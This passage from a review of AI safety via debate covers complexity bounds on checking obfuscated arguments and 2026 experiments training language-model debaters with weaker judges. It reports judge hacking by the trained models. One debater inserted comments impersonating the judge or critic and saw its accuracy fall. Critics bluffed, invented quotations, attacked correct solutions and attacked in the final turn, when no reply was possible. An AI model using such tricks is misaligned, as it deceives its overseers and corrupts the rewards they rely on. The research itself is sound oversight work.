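The proof compares a world in which Alice's claim is true with one in which different judgments on some of the bottom-level claims make it false. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, there is always a set of bottom-level claims that would overturn the conclusion but gets at most a 1/ρ^d share of the checker's questions. If the two worlds differ only there, a checker that asks m questions notices the difference with probability at most m/ρ^d. To be right with probability 1 − ε in both worlds, it needs

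m ≥ (1 − 2ε)ρ^d

90% accuracy over three levels therefore requires at least 52 questions when the sensitivity is 4, and at least 776,240 when each level is a chain of 99 steps.

The bound counts Bob's questions together with the judge's. In doubly-efficient debate, for instance, the judge answers only one question, but Bob does the rest of the checking. The bound therefore limits the total work of checking, not human time. A model that imitates the judge could do some of that work.

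The limit also assumes that the questions at the bottom of the tree are all different. If a thousand steps rely on the same fact, answering one question settles them all. The limit applies to a particular tree, so Alice may still have a more stable argument for the same claim.

The result is discouraging for long proofs in which every step is necessary, because checking one takes about as much work as reading it all. If such a proof has 1,000 distinct steps, ρ^d is 1,000 whether Alice presents it as a single list or as ten groups of ten groups of ten. The same goes for a claim that none of a program's 1,000 functions has a security hole, or for a plan that fails if any step fails. Barnes had wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones, but the lower bound shows that no protocol can do this for chains with little work if human judgment is its only source of information.

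### Ways past the limit

One possibility is to use what Bob knows. In the new protocol he could be as capable as Alice, but a random-number generator and a small calculation could do everything he does. If Bob could recognise false subclaims, he would go straight to the flaw, however sensitive the argument. Li and colleagues suggest that a protocol might use this ability, perhaps by exploiting Alice's computational limits, but they don't have such a protocol. The judge would also need to know when Bob's failure to find a flaw counts as evidence for Alice, which was the difficulty in the factoring example.

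The July revision of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* suggests a more practical approach, in which debaters write machine-checkable proofs of their mathematical subclaims in Lean, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and debate only the rest. The checker can verify every step with little computation, so a proof's sensitivity no longer matters. A person still has to judge whether the formal statement means the same as the original claim. The approach works best if arguments divide neatly into exact proofs and conclusions that rest on a lot of independent evidence, a division the revision calls an optimistic hope. A legal argument or a research plan can be a long chain of judgment calls, which Lean cannot check.

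In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) use one untrusted prover instead of two debaters. They object that debate needs two equally able models, one of them truthful. This objection is weaker against the October protocol, where Bob needs no special ability, but a method with one prover would still be simpler to train.

Such methods have existed for decades for problems that can be stated mathematically. They turn the problem into polynomials and test these at random points. This doesn't work for human judgment, because a person can say whether a contract clause is fair but cannot give the value of "fairness" at an arbitrary point on a curve. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) proves that some extra structure is necessary. If a computation relies on a random function, a verifier in general has to query that function about as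 often as the computation does, even if it can question the prover at length.

Chen and colleagues consider two kinds of structure. The first is robustness, which means that the result stays the same if up to a fraction ε of the human answers are wrong. The prover carries out the whole computation and sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of every question and answer, so that it cannot change them later. It then proves that these answers lead to the result. The verifier picks 2/ε of the answers at random and asks a person whether they are right. In the example of 66 papers out of 99, the result stays the same with up to 16 errors, so 13 questions are enough. If more than 16 answers are wrong, the verifier has at most a 14% chance of missing all the errors.

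This does not overcome the limit, because robustness is a special case of low sensitivity. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That corrects one person's mistake, but it doesn't solve the problem for a chain of necessary steps. If three people each judge 100 steps, two wrong answers out of 300 can still change the result if they fall on the same step, and the verifier has to check hundreds of answers to be likely to find them. The prover also has to do the full computation, which recursive debate avoids.

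The second kind of structure does get past the limit. If a low-degree polynomial describes all the answers, the verifier needs only one query, even for a chain. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking one random point will almost certainly expose a false record. A database can be put into this form, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that human judgment can, since that would require being able to "read the code" behind it. The guarantee also holds only against a prover that cannot break the cryptography.

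Both methods need a complete description of the computation before the prover starts, whereas in debate Alice can work out her decomposition as she goes. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested either method in practice. They also leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to describe, which is the problem a person faces when supervising an AI on work that no human can do.

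## What training language models by debate has shown

The theory assumes that the judge gets small questions right and that the debaters learn to play well. Experiments with language models have tested both assumptions. Most of the problems so far have come from judge hacking, in which a debater wins the judge's approval through persuasion or tricks rather than by being right.

Judge hacking is easy to confuse with obfuscation because a false claim can win either way, but only in an obfuscated argument are both debaters unable to show where the error is. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic problems that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often correctly pointed out the flaw. A better judge would have decided those debates correctly, but in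 an obfuscated argument it would have had no identified error to check.

### Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

The best evidence that debate training can work comes from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and becomes more likely to give the kind that earn rewards. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems on its own. The debater started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

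Alice writes a solution, Bob criticises it, and the judge votes eight times on whether her final answer is right. Alice's reward is her share of the votes and Bob's is the rest. One model plays both parts. Kenton and colleagues compared this with training Alice on the judge's votes without a critic, and with training her on the true answers, which served as an approximate upper bound on performance.

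Without a critic, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. She inserted comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, and by 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. With Bob as critic, the judge could tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling.

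On problems held back from training, peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with debate and 77.3% with the true answers. Debate therefore achieved about 45% of the gain from using the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points). Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than debate's small gain in peak accuracy. Developers who lack the true answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

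The result depended on capping the length of Bob's critiques, with limits between 50 and 150 words. In early runs without a cap, his critiques grew longer and he won almost every debate because the judge favoured wordy arguments. In a blog post of the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy then collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

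Even with the cap, Bob used capital letters and announced catastrophic flaws. One version of his instructions told him to confirm correct solutions, but he learned to attack them anyway because only attacks earned him a reward. Brown-Cohen and Kenton can accept much of this, since developers would keep only Alice's first answer after training and discard Bob. They worry more that the cap may stop Bob from explaining a subtle error.

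Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. Bob then bluffed, often inventing quotations from Alice's solution. Letting Alice reply restored her accuracy nearly to its level with the normal judge, although she too began using capital letters and making accusations.

This experiment was unlikely to produce obfuscated arguments. Alice never split her claim into parts that went unexamined, so Bob could check every line she showed him. She also had little reason to build such an argument. When Kenton and colleagues instructed her to give wrong answers, training returned her accuracy to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than misleading the judge.

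Kenton and colleagues came closer in a side experiment, where they used the true answers to train Bob on a fixed set of solutions. He learned to classify them accurately as right or wrong, but improved slowly when his reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict. An obfuscated argument would produce this pattern, since Bob would know that a solution was wrong but be unable to show why. So would a judge that was hard to persuade or noisy verdicts, which Kenton and colleagues consider the likely causes. Telling these explanations apart would require checking whether Bob's critiques named the actual mistake.

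### What a critic adds

Wells and colleagues, whose concurrent work Kenton and colleagues discuss, got a less encouraging result in July 2026. They trained Qwen3-30B debaters on easier mathematics problems, with the weaker Llama 3.1 8B as judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, and improved more than they did in training without a critic. But the judge rejected more and more of the correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn every solution harshly. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with a solution, then attacked it in the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

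Kenton and colleagues note that the Qwen model could already solve most of these problems, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues limited its reasoning to 768 tokens (short pieces of text). The published comparison also used only one run of each protocol. In any case, a correct solution has no flaw to find, so its rejection is judge hacking and is not evidence about obfuscation.

It is not yet clear whether the critic needs training. In Kenton and colleagues' early tests, a fixed critic did no better than having none, but the research group Arcadia Alignment found in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026) that a fixed critic was usually enough. The group replaced training with a method that needs less compute, generating many solutions and critiques and selecting the ones that did best with the judge. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to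 each of 28 coding, puzzle and formal-proof questions, then 50 critiques of each solution, and Qwen3.6-35B judged them.

On the coding questions, selecting the solutions the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic prevented this drop, but selecting the most effective critiques brought no clear further gain. Arcadia Alignment tested too few questions to rule out a small benefit. Real training might also teach debaters tricks that work on every question, which this method would miss. To save money, Arcadia Alignment ran the critic without hidden reasoning, and the critic often raised several false objections before a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it by then.

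In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critique helps a weaker judge, without training any models. A stronger model solved programming problems or visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 test, and a second copy of it agreed or disagreed with each answer. In the comparison condition, the solver argued for its own answer with no critic. The judge's score, macro-F1, gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot do well by approving everything.

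| Solver and critic | Judge | Task | Change in score with a critic (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the judge approving fewer wrong answers. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

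These tasks are also a poor place to look for obfuscation, because a single failing input proves a program wrong, and a critic who finds one can easily show it to the judge. In the two pairs that did not improve, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, which points to a lack of knowledge rather than obfuscation.

### A small test of prover-estimator debate

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models on a version of prover-estimator debate. Their main experiment used two copies of Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, as the prover (Alice) and the estimator (Bob), on multiple-choice questions about long reading passages. GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash stood in for the human judge.

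After up to 100 rounds of training, the estimator's accuracy was still around 60%, with no clear upward trend, and the prover had barely changed from the original model. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, the prover's subclaims were mostly unrelated to the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities stayed near 50%.

Guan and Hou conclude that the agents fell into degenerate strategies, some of which exploited weaknesses in the estimator. Their measurements show only that training failed, because the prover barely changed and so had not learned to exploit much. They also attribute the failure to the protocol's incentives and not only to scale, but their experiments used very small models and shallow debates, so they cannot settle whether the incentives were at fault.

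Guan and Hou also replaced the published reward rules, which make one player's gain the other's loss. They trained the estimator to match labels that the larger models gave each subclaim, and rewarded the prover for exposing poor estimates and for reaching correct answers. They did follow the recommendation to update the estimator more often than the prover, at a ratio of five to one.

Those labels make the experiment a poor test of obfuscation, because nobody can supply them for an obfuscated argument. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they planted no hidden flaws and did not measure obfuscation.

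Lechner and colleagues describe a different learning problem, in which debaters see only the judge's verdicts. They argue that counting wins and losses is then a poor training objective, and they propose regret instead, which measures how far a debater falls short of what it could have achieved. Guan and Hou's estimator had far more information than verdicts alone and still did not improve, so model size and label noise are more likely explanations. Alice in the DeepMind experiment did learn from verdicts alone, so the worst cases that Lechner and colleagues construct don't always arise in practice.

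### Human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) compared human and model judges. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological development, and another defended a false one. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. The researchers recruited non-experts and arranged for about half to start with a false belief about the general topic.

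Human judges choosing between two statements picked the true one 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, which is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A single adviser arguing for one answer did not improve their accuracy. Results for model judges were mixed. In one setting, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. The models had less room to improve than the people, so the contrast in the paper's title is less stark than it sounds.

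Carro and colleagues did not train the debaters, so they had no chance to learn what sways a human judge. With training, they might learn quickly. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found that AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. Much of the advantage came from giving more information faster. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI limited to human speed and message length, which suggests that a word limit might also protect human judges. But these contests were one-sided, so they did not test what happens when both sides are equally persuasive, as they would be in a debate.

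Konstantinos Voudouris of the UK AI Security Institute reported at the London Alignment Workshop 2026 that debate can backfire when debaters exploit judges' systematic biases. Voudouris and colleagues have suggested diverse juries as a remedy, and Carro and colleagues tried several kinds. Weighted voting raised human groups' accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but no method significantly helped groups of models. When similar judges deliberated, a lone judge with the right answer gave way more often than a lone judge with the wrong one. Even if a jury corrects its members' biases, it cannot check a flaw that neither debater can find.

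### The missing test for obfuscation

Irving's view in 2025 was that work since 2020 had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and the 2026 experiments give no reason to revise it. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in June 2026, Irving said that models can manage only a couple of turns of adversarial reasoning before their accuracy breaks down. People can debate for hours and exchange dozens of points. If Irving is right, current models may be unable to sustain the long arguments in which obfuscation would be most likely to appear.

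In the discussion under Brown-Cohen and Irving's 2025 post, Barnes called for experiments with well-informed, well-trained human judges who engage deeply with the arguments. She wanted researchers to test whether debate finds the correct answer "with very high reliability", not only whether it beats a baseline by a statistically significant margin. Detecting a small difference takes many debates, so researchers have to keep each one cheap and shallow. Irving agreed and said this high standard had set Barnes's 2020 experiments apart from some later work. The human judges in Carro and colleagues' experiment fell far short of the 90% that Barnes's group had aimed for.

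A useful test would need claims that the honest debater knows are false but that are supported by arguments too long or intricate to check in full. Researchers would have to record who won and whether the honest debater found the error. They would also need true claims with equally long arguments, to detect judges who reject every complicated argument.

Through its Alignment Project, a £30 million research programme, the UK AI Security Institute has asked for a dataset of debate questions on which a dishonest system could successfully use obfuscated arguments. It has also called for work on the design of human studies, starting with small trials. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published such a dataset or a new human study of obfuscation, though projects under way may produce one.

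Irving has since left the institute to co-found Resolution, a non-profit that plans to combine theory and experiments on debate and other methods. In its launch post, Resolution asks whether practical training can reach the safe strategies that the theory predicts, but reports no experiment on obfuscation.
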